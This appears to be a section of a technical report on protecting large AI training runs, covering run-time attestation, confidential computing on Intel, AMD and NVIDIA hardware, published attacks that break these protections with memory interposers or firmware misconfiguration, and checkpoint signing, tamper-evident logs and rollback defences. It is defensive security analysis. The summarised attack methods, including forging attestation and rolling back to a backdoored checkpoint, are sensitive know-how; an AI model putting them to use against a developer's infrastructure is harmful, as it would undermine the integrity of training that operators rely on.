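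Run-time measurement is meant to cover software loaded after start-up. IMA can keep adding to its log, and to the TPM's registers, whenever the kernel loads a new program or library. If an intruder starts an unapproved tool on the tenth day of a run, the verifier can detect it, but only by requesting another report.

Spina and colleagues turn this into a routine. Their framework, published for comment in May 2026, repeats the checks throughout a job, every 60 seconds by default. It divides the evidence into three layers:

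| Layer | What it checks | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Processor, GPU and firmware | Pass or fail |
| Image | Operating system, containers and other approved files | Pass or fail |
| Run-time | Kernel memory and the behaviour of programs | Pass, alert or fail |

The run-time layer hashes parts of the kernel that shouldn't change, such as the table that directs programs' requests to the right kernel function. It also compares the loaded drivers with an approved list and watches which programs start and where they connect. After an alert, the server stays in the job while someone investigates. A server that fails in any layer loses its keys and credentials, and the recommended response is to replace all its software rather than repair it. A server that stops reporting for twice the normal interval also fails, so an attacker can't escape the checks by blocking the reports.

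Examining kernel memory can involve gigabytes of data, too much to send across the network every minute. The framework therefore compares the measurements inside the server, in an area that the host's operating system can't read or change, and sends out only a signed verdict. The verdict is reliable only if the hardware keeps that area isolated.

The workload grows quickly with the size of the cluster. With one report per GPU every 60 seconds, 100,000 GPUs would produce 144 million reports a day, and the 12,500 servers would receive 18 million verdicts. If one verdict in a million were a false failure, the cluster would lose 18 healthy servers a day, a noticeable addition to its roughly 80 daily hardware and software failures. A longer interval would reduce the number of both reports and false failures.

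By the time a server fails a check, the other servers will already have applied its gradients. At 20 seconds a step, it can contribute to three steps between checks, or six before missing reports count as a failure. To be safe, the developer would have to return to a checkpoint from before the server's last good report, which could lose over half an hour of training if the cluster saves one every 100 steps. On 100,000 GPUs that is about 55,000 GPU-hours, so an operator would probably want a person to confirm the failure before restoring the checkpoint.

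The behavioural checks suit a main training run better than a research cluster. A long run starts the same programs and connects to the same machines for weeks, so an unexpected command stands out. Researchers try new code every day, so a strict profile would block much of their work.

Spina and colleagues acknowledge that their checks miss some attacks. An attacker can use Linux's own debugging hooks to redirect kernel functions without changing the tables that the basic checks hash. A program that stays within its normal behaviour raises no alert. The framework also doesn't cover physical attacks or attacks that change only data. Their example of the latter is changing the setting that marks a user as an administrator, but altering the weights or the optimizer state in memory is also a data-only attack. The server would still be running approved software on approved firmware, so it would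 pass every check while training continued from the attacker's values.

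## Can confidential computing protect a job from the machine's own operator?

Measured boot doesn't stop someone who controls a server's hypervisor from editing the weights in memory. That person might work for the cloud provider or the developer, or be an intruder who has gained root. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by running the job inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the host's operating system and hypervisor can't read or change. The job receives its secrets only after attestation.

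### How the processor keeps the hypervisor out

The main products for servers are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). Each protects a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential VM. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time to the VM and can shut it down, but it cannot access the VM's contents.

The processor encrypts whatever the confidential VM writes to main memory, with a key that the hypervisor never receives. The hypervisor therefore can't read the data, but with encryption alone it could still overwrite a page of memory, or save an encrypted page and put it back later. To prevent this, the processor also controls which software can write to each page. On AMD's chips, the Reverse Map Table lists the owner of each page, and the hardware blocks the hypervisor from writing to a confidential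 VM's pages. On Intel's chips, the TDX module, a program signed by Intel, manages the confidential VM's memory in place of the hypervisor.

Putting back an old copy is called a replay. SEV-SNP stops the hypervisor from replaying pages, which earlier versions of AMD's technology did not, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026). But this rule applies only to requests that pass through the processor. The encryption can't recognise an old copy by itself, because in simplified form it computes:

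*stored value = E(key, address, data)*

The encryption formula contains no time or version number, so the same data at the same address always gives the same stored value, and an old value decrypts without an error. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) calls the missing property freshness.

Messages between the processor and an NVIDIA GPU have stronger protection because a tag reveals changes and a counter reveals old messages being resent. The table shows what protects the data in each place.

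| Where the data is | What hides it | What stops changes | What stops older copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory, AMD SEV-SNP | Encryption | Page ownership checks on the hypervisor | Page ownership checks on the hypervisor |
| Main memory, Intel TDX | Encryption | Access checks on host software and, in some configurations, a tag | Access checks on host software |
| Messages between CPU and GPU | Encryption | A tag on each message | A message counter |
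| GPU memory | The GPU's access controls | The GPU's access controls | The GPU's access controls |

GPU memory relies on access controls because its chips are inside the GPU's package, where an attacker would find it hard to attach anything.

### One batch, from storage to checkpoint

A single batch of training data passes through most of these protections:

1. The server starts the confidential VM. A key broker checks the attestation reports from the processor and the GPU, then sends the VM the keys to the training data and checkpoints.
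2. The VM fetches an encrypted batch from storage. The host's disk and network software handles only the encrypted file, and the training program decrypts it inside the VM.
3. The GPU driver, which also runs inside the VM, encrypts the batch again with a key that it shares only with the GPU. It places the result in a bounce buffer, an area of main memory that the host can also access.
4. The GPU collects the message from the buffer, checks it and decrypts it into its own memory.
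5. The GPU runs the training step on the decrypted data.
6. When a checkpoint is due, the weights and optimizer state return through the bounce buffer in the same way. The training program encrypts them with a storage key and sends them to the checkpoint store.

The bounce buffer looks like the weak point, since the hypervisor can overwrite anything in it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain why this doesn't help an attacker. The sender computes a tag for each message:

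*tag = T(key, message number, encrypted data)*

If the hypervisor changes one bit of message 41, the GPU computes a different tag and reports an error. If the hypervisor resends message 40 in place of 41, the check also fails, because the GPU keeps its own count and uses 41 when computing the tag. The operator can therefore stop the training but can't secretly make the GPU train on an altered or repeated batch.

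During the run, the GPU also disables its debugging port and lets the server's BMC read only general information about the card's health. On the processor's side, devices can access only the memory pages that the VM has marked as shared. A compromised DPU therefore couldn't write to the job's private memory, which should block the kind of attack that Eclypsium used to change a running model's weights.

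NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists storage and network security as outside the scope of its design for confidential containers, so the developer's own software has to encrypt the files and add authentication tags. Even then, an old checkpoint has a valid tag and decrypts with the right key. If a server fails and the host supplies last week's checkpoint at the restart, the VM will load it and continue from it. To detect the substitution, the job needs a record of its latest checkpoint that the host can't alter.

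An altered training container that an insider has got approved would also run inside the TEE, where the operator's security tools couldn't examine it.

### From one GPU to a cluster

NVIDIA's three latest GPU generations differ mainly in how many GPUs one protected environment can contain and in how they handle traffic over NVLink, the fast local link between GPUs.

| Generation | Largest protected group | NVLink traffic |
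|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Eight GPUs in one confidential VM | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Eight GPUs in one confidential VM | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Inside the protected domain |

On Hopper, the GPUs in a server exchange gradients without encryption. Someone able to tap or alter the links on the server's internal boards could read or change the gradients, although this would probably be much harder than the attacks on ordinary memory modules described below. Blackwell encrypts this traffic. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin rack as a single security domain that includes the links between its chips.

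Even a rack is small compared with a large training run. A job on 100,000 GPUs would need 12,500 protected groups on Hopper or Blackwell, or about 1,400 on Vera Rubin. The key broker must check the processor and every GPU in each group before it releases any keys. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a service that verifies evidence from the processor and GPU together.

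The groups also have to exchange gradients over the network. In an ordinary cluster, GPUDirect RDMA lets the network card read and write GPU memory directly. NVIDIA's confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell blocks this because the card is outside the protected environment. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), data instead goes from the first GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the second server's processor, and then to the second GPU. Each transfer between a processor and a GPU passes through a bounce buffer.

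The planned solution is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a standard that would let a confidential VM accept a network card into its protected environment, with encrypted and integrity-protected traffic between them. The card's firmware would then need attestation too. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) had expected NVIDIA to need a change like this before confidential computing could work efficiently across many servers. Asad and Grunseid's test system did not yet support TDISP.

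On Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's BlueField Astra design lets the cloud provider keep control of the network by routing all network control through a DPU that runs the provider's software. This stops one customer from interfering with another's traffic, but it puts a dishonest provider in a good position to alter gradients. To prevent this, the protected groups would have to encrypt their traffic end to end, with tags and counters like those on the link between processor and GPU. The provider could still stall the job by delaying or dropping gradients, but it could not change them unnoticed.

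### What it costs to train this way

The best-known performance figures are for inference, the use of a finished model. NVIDIA reports up to 98% of normal speed, and Asad and Grunseid, who work at the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, measured a performance loss of 1% to 3% on a well-configured system. The loss is larger for training. Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with confidential mode on and off, using one server with eight B200 GPUs.

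| Model | Time per step, off | Time per step, on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The calculations ran at normal speed in all three jobs. The delay came from encrypting the data sent between GPUs, which cut NVLink's bandwidth by 10% to 18% and made small messages take about four times as long. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, a 13% slowdown would be equivalent to losing about 11,500 of them.

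Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found far larger slowdowns in an earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. Training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. NVIDIA had not yet released software for encrypted training across several GPUs, so they imitated it with their own encryption programs, which ran on the GPUs and competed with the training for processing power. Their totals are therefore a poor guide to Blackwell, but their analysis explains why communication is the main source of the slowdown.

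The GPUs in their tests added up gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With *n* GPUs, each piece needs *n* − 1 transfers to collect the sum and another *n* − 1 to distribute it. A GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another in each transfer, and a training step repeats the whole exchange *k* times for different parts of the model:

*encryptions and decryptions per GPU = 4k(n − 1)*

GPT-2 XL needed 142 exchanges per step, so each of the four GPUs performed 1,704 of these operations. When the researchers combined the gradients into fewer, larger messages, the slowdown fell from 41.6 times to about 3 times. In ordinary training, small messages help because GPUs can send some gradients while still calculating others. With encryption, many small messages slow training down, so developers may have to retune a training program that already runs well.

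Nobody has published a measurement of confidential training across many servers with current hardware, and it could be considerably slower than ordinary training. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 to 10 GB a second on the encrypted path between processor and GPU. A typical training server has a 400-gigabit network card for each GPU, which can move 50 GB a second. If all traffic between servers took the encrypted path, its top speed would fall to between a fifth and a fourteenth of normal. The effect on a run depends on how much of that traffic the GPUs can send while they calculate. Loading a checkpoint would be affected less. Even at 3.5 GB a second each, eight GPUs could load the 1,295 GB of a Solar Open checkpoint in under a minute, whereas the real cluster took half an hour to load its data from storage.

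Confidential mode also makes it harder for engineers to investigate slow or faulty machines. It switches off the GPU's performance counters and makes its built-in timers unreliable, because an attacker could use either to infer what the job is doing. NVIDIA offers a development mode that keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on, so a team could reproduce a problem and study it there, but not in the protected run itself.

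### Attacks by the host's software

Confidential computing is supposed to protect a job from a malicious host, so a successful software attack by the host defeats its purpose. Researchers published several such attacks against AMD's processors in 2026.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that ETH Zurich disclosed in April. The attacker controls the server's UEFI firmware, which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted. That firmware helps configure the network that carries data inside the processor. By misconfiguring this network, the researchers prevented AMD's security processor from setting up the Reverse Map Table, while SEV-SNP reported that everything had started correctly. The hypervisor could then read and change the confidential VM's memory and forge attestation reports, and the attack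 worked every time. AMD issued firmware updates, but in September *Mior* (2026) showed that a different misconfiguration of the same network could achieve much the same result, also without physical access.

StackWarp alters the processor's record of where a running program keeps its temporary data, without attacking the encryption, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). This lets the host run its own code inside the confidential VM, where it could alter the training program. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and had released most of the fixes in 2025. Another attack, *SKYFALL*, lets privileged software read data from confidential VMs but not change it. It threatens a training run less directly, although a stolen key could make later tampering possible.

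A verifier can deal with most such flaws by rejecting servers with old firmware, but this works only if a server can't falsify its firmware version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's third-generation EPYC processors that extracts the secret seed behind their attestation keys. AMD derives each key from this seed and the firmware version. Someone with the seed could therefore calculate the key for the newest version and use it to sign a false report that the processor is up to date. Later firmware can't make a stolen seed secret again, so the verifier would have to stop accepting that processor.

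NVIDIA's side has received less outside scrutiny. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how the GPU's confidential mode works and tested whether it protects each data path between processor and GPU. They described the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, and reported their security findings to NVIDIA. Fewer attacks on GPUs have been published, perhaps partly because few people can examine them.

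### Attacks on the memory modules

An operator can also open the server. Main memory sits on removable modules, and the operator can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot. Since late 2024, researchers have broken every major server TEE through its memory. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), listed in the table, is an older TEE that protects single programs. It still matters for confidential VMs because TDX uses it to produce attestation reports.

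| Attack | Physical access and cost | What it broke | Did forged attestation follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Brief access to a memory module, about $10 | AMD SEV-SNP | Yes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 interposer, about $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Yes, on AMD |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 interposer, under $1,000 | Intel SGX | Yes |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 interposer, under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Yes, on Intel |
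| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 interposer, under $200 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP in part | Yes, on TDX |

In each case the attacker also controls the host's software, as an operator does.

BadRAM and Battering RAM made two memory addresses point to the same physical location. The attacker could then reach protected data through the second address, which the processor didn't recognise as belonging to the confidential VM. AMD responded to BadRAM with firmware that checks for such duplicates when the server starts. Battering RAM's interposer behaved normally during start-up and created the duplicates afterwards, so the check found nothing.

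The attacks in WireTap and TEE.fail only record memory traffic. An attacker who records enough of it can work out secrets from repeated encrypted values. On TDX, TEE.fail obtained a key that Intel's attestation system relies on. With that key, an attacker can make an ordinary virtual machine pass as a confidential one. TEE.fail also showed that this undermines NVIDIA's confidential mode, because a GPU workload can then appear protected when it is not.

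DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, exploits the lack of freshness protection. Its interposer discards chosen writes, so the processor later reads the old value as if it were current. On TDX, they used this to switch a confidential VM into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory, which an administrator might have noticed. This one runs at full speed and can be installed in minutes.

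None of these devices can reach GPU memory, which holds most of the weights during a run. An attacker would instead use them to change the training program in main memory, steal the checkpoint keys or get an unprotected server admitted to the job.

Intel and AMD acknowledged the DDRop findings but replied that the attack is outside their threat models because it needs physical access, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. This position is consistent and may satisfy a developer that runs its own guarded building and worries mainly about remote intruders. It is much less useful to a developer that rents servers and wants protection from the operator, whose employees have access to the machines. NVIDIA's position is somewhat confusing. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" but list memory interposers among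 the basic physical attacks that confidential mode should withstand, and NVIDIA depends on Intel and AMD to provide that protection for main memory.

A lasting repair would need new processors whose memory encryption includes a version number or something equivalent, because software can't add this feature to existing chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that Intel's SGX for consumer computers resisted these attacks because its encryption varied with every write, but that Intel discontinued it, partly because it slowed the processor.

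Until then, the alternatives are to restrict who can get near the servers or to make tampering visible. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines in addition to the chip maker's certificate, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence that a confidential VM is running in a known data centre. Both would help against an outsider who takes a server home, extracts its key and forges reports from there, but neither would stop the data centre's own staff. Petrie and Aarne's proposal covers staff better, by sealing each accelerator in an enclosure that shows signs of tampering so that an inspector could discover interference with a large number of devices. But a training run would need frequent inspections, since a single compromised server could do the damage.

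### Removing the CPU from what must be trusted

Most of these attacks begin with the CPU, but they affect the GPU too. If the host breaks into the confidential VM, it also controls the GPU driver and the key that the driver shares with the GPU. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) identify a related gap in current hardware, which is that Blackwell depends on a TEE in the CPU for its memory isolation and its checks on code. They would prefer the accelerator to control both itself.

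*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a confidential computing system built by changing the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator. The design treats the host's processor, operating system and driver as untrusted. The owners of the model and the data agree keys directly with the accelerator, and the host only passes encrypted files along.

The design depends on a strict order of steps. The host first copies the encrypted model and data into the accelerator's memory. The accelerator locks the host out of that memory and only then decrypts the model and data. When the calculation ends, it encrypts the result before letting the host collect it. If the host interrupts the lockout, the accelerator never starts decrypting.

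Locking the memory is not enough, because the host also sends the list of operations to perform. A malicious host could leave out an operation, change the order or substitute another program. The model's owner therefore computes an authentication code over the programs in their correct sequence:

*code = MAC(owner's key, program 1, program 2, program 3, ...)*

The accelerator recomputes the code from the programs it has received and won't run them if the two codes don't match. It also checks that each task on the list points to the right program. Dhar and colleagues call this task attestation. Measured boot doesn't provide this check, so a server with approved firmware could still perform the wrong calculations. Task attestation checks much of the function *f* in a training step just before the accelerator runs it.

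Dhar and colleagues measured a very low overhead, between 0.03% and 0.9%, for inference on models with up to 13 billion weights. They did not measure training, though they say the programming interface would let developers train models without changing their workflow. A large run would also need protected links between accelerators, which caused the overhead on Blackwell. Like run-time checks on programs' behaviour, task attestation would probably suit a main training run better than research work, because each change to the program would need a new authentication code.

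Ascend-CC still requires trust in the accelerator's maker, whose signed firmware does all the checking. It also doesn't consider attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use. Its prototype shows that an accelerator doesn't need the CPU's protection, but a developer can't add this design to NVIDIA's GPUs without NVIDIA's help, because they run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to approach chip makers while new chips are still being designed, since such features take years to develop.

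## How are checkpoints hashed, signed and logged?

A trusted execution environment protects the weights only while a server is using them. The saved copy, or checkpoint, goes to shared storage, where administrators and intruders may be able to change it, and a job may load it hours or weeks later. Unlike the weights in memory, a checkpoint shouldn't change once it is saved, so a hash can reveal tampering. The developer has to compute the hash quickly and keep its record away from attackers. The job also has to resume from the right checkpoint, because an old one matches its recorded hash too.

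### From shards to a signed manifest

No single machine in a large run holds the whole checkpoint. Each saves a shard, its own part of the weights and optimizer state. Suppose 2,000 machines reach step 50,000 and save their shards:

1. Each machine cuts its shard into chunks and hashes them, building a small Merkle tree with one top hash.
2. A coordinator combines the 2,000 shard hashes, in a fixed order, into a larger Merkle tree with a single top hash.
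3. The coordinator writes a manifest, a short record that contains this top hash and describes the checkpoint.
4. A signing service on a separate machine checks that the manifest follows from the previous one, signs it and adds it to a log.
5. Before a job resumes from the checkpoint, it checks the signature, finds the manifest in the log and compares the entries with the values it expects.
6. Each machine reads its part of the checkpoint into memory, hashes it there and compares the result. If any hash is wrong, the job stops before it runs a training step.

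For checkpoint number *k*, the signing service computes:

- *manifest*ₖ = (run, step, top hash, code version, data position, H(*manifest*ₖ₋₁))
- *signature*ₖ = Sign(private key, H(*manifest*ₖ))

Each entry exposes a different substitution.

| Entry | What it exposes |
|---|---|
| Run | A checkpoint from another run by the same developer |
| Step | A checkpoint from another point in this run |
| Top hash | Changed, missing or exchanged shards |
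| Code version, including settings | Genuine weights that resume with altered code or a different learning rate |
| Data position | Skipped or repeated training data |
| Hash of the previous manifest | A checkpoint from an abandoned branch of the run |

The checkpoint already contains the data position. Copying it into the manifest lets the signing service compare it with the step number. Early in the Solar Open run, for example, each step used 13,440 passages, so 100 steps should have advanced the position by 1,344,000.

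Signing each shard separately would be simpler but weaker. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users can mix and match files that have separate signatures. An attacker could combine 1,999 shards from step 50,000 with one from step 40,000, and every signature would still be valid. A single top hash prevents this. If a run resumes on a different number of machines, the chunks inside each shard let each machine check only the pieces it needs from several old shards.

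Developers can build the manifest on an existing file format. in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, part of an open-source system for recording how software was made, defines a statement that lists files by name and hash and can include claims about them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, builds on this in its OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that one signature covers the hashes of all of a model's files. When they wrote, support for extra entries, such as the training data and hardware, was planned but not yet available. Developers would therefore have to define their own fields for the step number, data position and link to the previous manifest.

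In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose attaching a longer list of claims to a model's hash, including library versions, random seeds, driver versions and a checksum of the training logs. A "promotion gate" would check these claims before a model enters a trusted system, then allow, quarantine or block the model. Tan et al. have not yet tested the gate.

Quarantining a checkpoint in the middle of a run leaves thousands of GPUs idle while someone investigates. An operator might prefer the job to fall back automatically to the last checkpoint that passes. But an attacker who can damage the newest checkpoint could then make the run repeat work, more than two hours of it each time on the Solar Open cluster. Any automatic fallback should therefore also alert a person.

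### How long hashing takes

If a checkpoint stores the 12 bytes per weight needed to resume training and two more for a 16-bit copy of the weight, a model with a trillion weights has a 14 TB checkpoint. A standard hash function such as SHA-256 processes data in blocks, and each block's calculation needs the previous block's result, so several processor cores can't share the work of hashing one file.

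Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, reported that its model-signing tool signed a 14 GB model in 12.2 seconds without splitting the files, or about 1.15 GB a second. At that speed, one core would need almost three and a half hours for the 14 TB checkpoint. If 2,000 machines divided the checkpoint equally, each would hash its 7 GB in about six seconds.

Splitting the work within each machine helps too. When the tool hashed the same model in 1 GB pieces on 48 virtual processors, signing took 2.1 seconds. About one second of that was fixed overhead, since even an 8 KB model took about one second to sign. On a small machine with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory, signing took about two minutes with or without splitting. The model didn't fit in memory, so reading from disk was probably the bottleneck. Sigstore ran each test only once, so these figures are rough.

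On a real cluster, reading the files can also take longer than hashing them. If the 60 servers in the Solar Open run split a 1,295 GB checkpoint evenly, each would hash about 22 GB, which would take 19 seconds at the slower of Sigstore's two speeds. Loading the data from storage took half an hour. The servers could also hash each chunk as it arrived, so most of the hashing would happen during loading.

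Hashing each checkpoint when saving it also takes little time. If training stopped for six seconds of hashing every half hour, the run would lose about 0.3% of its time. Many training programs avoid this pause by copying the checkpoint to main memory and saving it in the background.

### Hashing on the GPU

The weights are already in GPU memory when a job saves them, and *Sentry* shows how to hash them there. Each GPU thread hashes a block of 8,192 bytes, and the threads then combine the results in pairs until one hash remains. The largest model in the tests, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights and takes up 8.6 GB. An ordinary program took up to 26 seconds to hash it on the CPU, depending on the hash function.

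The fastest GPU method was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU program across the models and hash functions tested. The largest speed-up would cut 26 seconds of hashing to about a tenth of a second. The gain was smaller for SHA-256 because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Memory use also matters, since a training job leaves little GPU memory free. For GPT2-XL, the fastest method needed only 54 MB of extra memory, while a simpler one that first gathered all the layers needed 8.6 GB.

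These multiples overstate the practical advantage, because the CPU program processed each model in a single sequence. Sigstore's own timings fell about sixfold when it used many processors. If 2,000 machines can each finish in a few seconds on their CPUs, the extra speed hardly matters for checkpoints saved every half hour.

A better reason to check checkpoints on the GPU is that the job will use the data there. Some clusters load checkpoints straight from storage into GPU memory, and checking them on the CPU would force the data to take a slower route. It would also give a compromised hypervisor or DPU a chance to replace the data after the check and before the job uses it.

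*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, Intel, 2025) aims to close this gap. Several GPUs hash their own shards and combine the results in one Merkle tree. The full design also places the CPU and GPU in one protected environment, but that depends on Intel's implementation of the TDISP standard, TDX Connect, which the paper lists as a future capability.

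Their sample code reintroduces the gap. To load a model, it reads and hashes the file, then opens the file again to load the weights. Someone who replaced the file between the two reads could get unchecked weights into the job. To save a checkpoint, the code writes it to disk and then reads it back to compute the hash, so a change made in between would receive a valid hash. A safer program would hash the copy in memory and load or save that same copy.

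Sentry can also check training data as it arrives. Jobs usually shuffle their data, so a hash that depends on order would not work. Sentry instead adds up the hashes of the samples:

*total = h(sample 1) + h(sample 2) + ... (mod q)*

Here *q* is a fixed number that keeps the total to a set length. The total is the same whatever order its terms are added in, and the program compares it with the data provider's signed value after the last batch. The program therefore detects an altered sample only after the model has trained on the entire dataset, which in pretraining may be the end of the run.

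### Where to keep the signing key

Anyone who has the private key can sign a false manifest, so the key should not be on the training machines. Sentry copies it into GPU memory and signs there, which exposes it to attacks such as GPUBreach that gain access to all of the card's memory. This risk is unnecessary because the GPU could send its short hash to a separate machine for signing.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that signs with a key but never releases it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) can sign with keys held in an HSM. The HSM prevents an intruder from stealing the key, but an intruder who controls the coordinator can still send the HSM a false manifest to sign.

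The signing service should therefore refuse to sign a manifest that doesn't link to the last one it signed, or that repeats a step number without an approved reason. It should accept requests only from servers that have passed attestation, and the people who run the training cluster should not administer it.

Sigstore also lets developers sign models without a long-lived key. Its *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a training job that proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log stores the signature and certificate. This avoids much of the key management that Chaudhuri and colleagues blame for the low use of signing on Hugging Face.

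An insider who controls the job's identity can still get a certificate and sign an altered checkpoint. The public log is meant to let the company catch this by searching for signatures under its name that it didn't make. Sigstore leaves that monitoring to the company, so a false signature could go unnoticed for months if it doesn't check.

A public log would also show competitors when a company saves its checkpoints. Sigstore's software can use a private log instead, but then the company's own administrators run it, so someone else needs a way to check that they haven't rewritten it.

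### Tamper-evident logs

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each value includes the one before it:

*c*ₙ = H(*c*ₙ₋₁, *entry*ₙ)

If someone changes entry 300, *c*₃₀₀ and every later value change, so anyone who kept a copy of a later value can detect the tampering. The manifests already form such a chain, because each contains the hash of the previous one. But checking that entry 300 belongs to a chain of 4,000 means recomputing 3,700 values.

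A log built as a Merkle tree makes this much faster. The log's operator can show that the log contains a particular manifest by supplying an inclusion proof, the short list of neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root. For 4,000 entries, about three months of checkpoints at Meta's rate, the proof contains 12 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains everything in an earlier version. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has six:

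- *R*₄ = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)
- *R*₆ = H(*R*₄, *h*₅₆)

The operator sends the auditor *R*₆ and *h*₅₆. The auditor combines *h*₅₆ with the saved *R*₄ and compares the result with *R*₆. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged. If the operator had rewritten entry 2, the new tree would contain a different value in place of *R*₄, and the operator could not feasibly find a value of *h*₅₆ that made the auditor's result match. Proofs for other log sizes may need several hashes, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the log's length.

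A dishonest operator could instead keep two logs, one with the genuine checkpoint for the auditor and one with the attacker's checkpoint for the training job. Each log would pass its own consistency checks. Independent parties called witnesses can prevent this. Each witness remembers the latest root and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof.

Suppose there are three witnesses and the job accepts a root only if at least two have signed it. Two conflicting logs would need four signatures from three witnesses, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. The witnesses see only roots and proofs, so they learn nothing about the weights.

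These proofs can reveal that an entry has changed, but the operator needs copies in write-once storage to restore it. The log is tiny compared with the checkpoints, so several organisations could each keep a full copy indefinitely. A signed record in Sentry with a single hash takes 558 bytes, so similar records for all 523 Solar Open checkpoints would fit in about 300 KB.

### Rollback to an old checkpoint

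In a rollback attack, someone with write access to storage replaces the newest checkpoint with an older genuine one. Suppose an attacker replaces the files for step 50,000 with those for step 40,000, including the old manifest and signature. All the hashes match and the signature is valid, so a job that checks nothing else will resume from step 40,000. At 20 seconds a step, this loses more than two days of training. The attacker may also want an older version because it contains a backdoor that the developers have since removed.

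Sigstore's standard check would accept the old files. It confirms who signed them and that the log contains the signature, and both remain true. To detect the rollback, the job also has to find out which checkpoint is the newest:

1. The job sends a nonce to the witnesses.
2. The witnesses sign the latest root together with the nonce.
3. The log's operator supplies the last manifest, with a proof that it is the final entry under that root.
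4. The job compares this manifest with the one in storage and finds that the log has reached step 50,000.

Without the nonce, an attacker could replay a root that the witnesses signed when step 40,000 was the newest checkpoint. The same procedure prevents the host of a confidential VM from passing off last week's encrypted checkpoint as the newest one at a restart.

An attacker could also stop new manifests from reaching the log, so that an old checkpoint still appears to be the newest. To prevent this, the job should wait for the witnesses to confirm each save and raise an alarm if no confirmation arrives before the next save is due. Deleting the newest checkpoint files would still force the run to go back to an older checkpoint. The log would show that the deleted files had existed, but only a locked copy could replace them.

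Developers sometimes have good reason to roll back to an older checkpoint, such as when a faulty server has corrupted the weights. A rule that always requires the newest checkpoint would prevent this. The job could instead accept an older one if the log contains a new entry, signed by two people, that authorises the rollback.

Resuming training from step 40,000 produces a second checkpoint for step 45,000, and both checkpoints have valid signatures. The hash of the previous manifest shows which one belongs to the current branch.

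### Sigstore, Atlas and AIBoMGen

OMS and Sigstore show who signed a set of files and whether the files have changed since, but not how training produced them. Two research systems, Atlas and AIBoMGen, also record the training process.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that runs the training code in a trusted execution environment and records the data, settings, software and resulting model at each stage. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back to its data.

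*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that runs the training itself and signs a list of the job's inputs and outputs. Users can submit data, a starting model and settings but can't run their own code, so they have no direct way to falsify the record.

| System | What it records | What a verifier has to trust | What its developers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
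| OMS with Sigstore | The hash of every file in a model | The signer, the certificate authority and the log | 14 GB signed in 2.1 or 12.2 seconds |
| Atlas | Inputs, outputs, settings and software at each stage, with links between stages | Intel's TDX, the log's operator and the verification service | Training slowed by less than 8% |
| AIBoMGen | Data, starting model, settings, container image, results and logs | The platform and its single signing key | About 0.4 seconds for each record |

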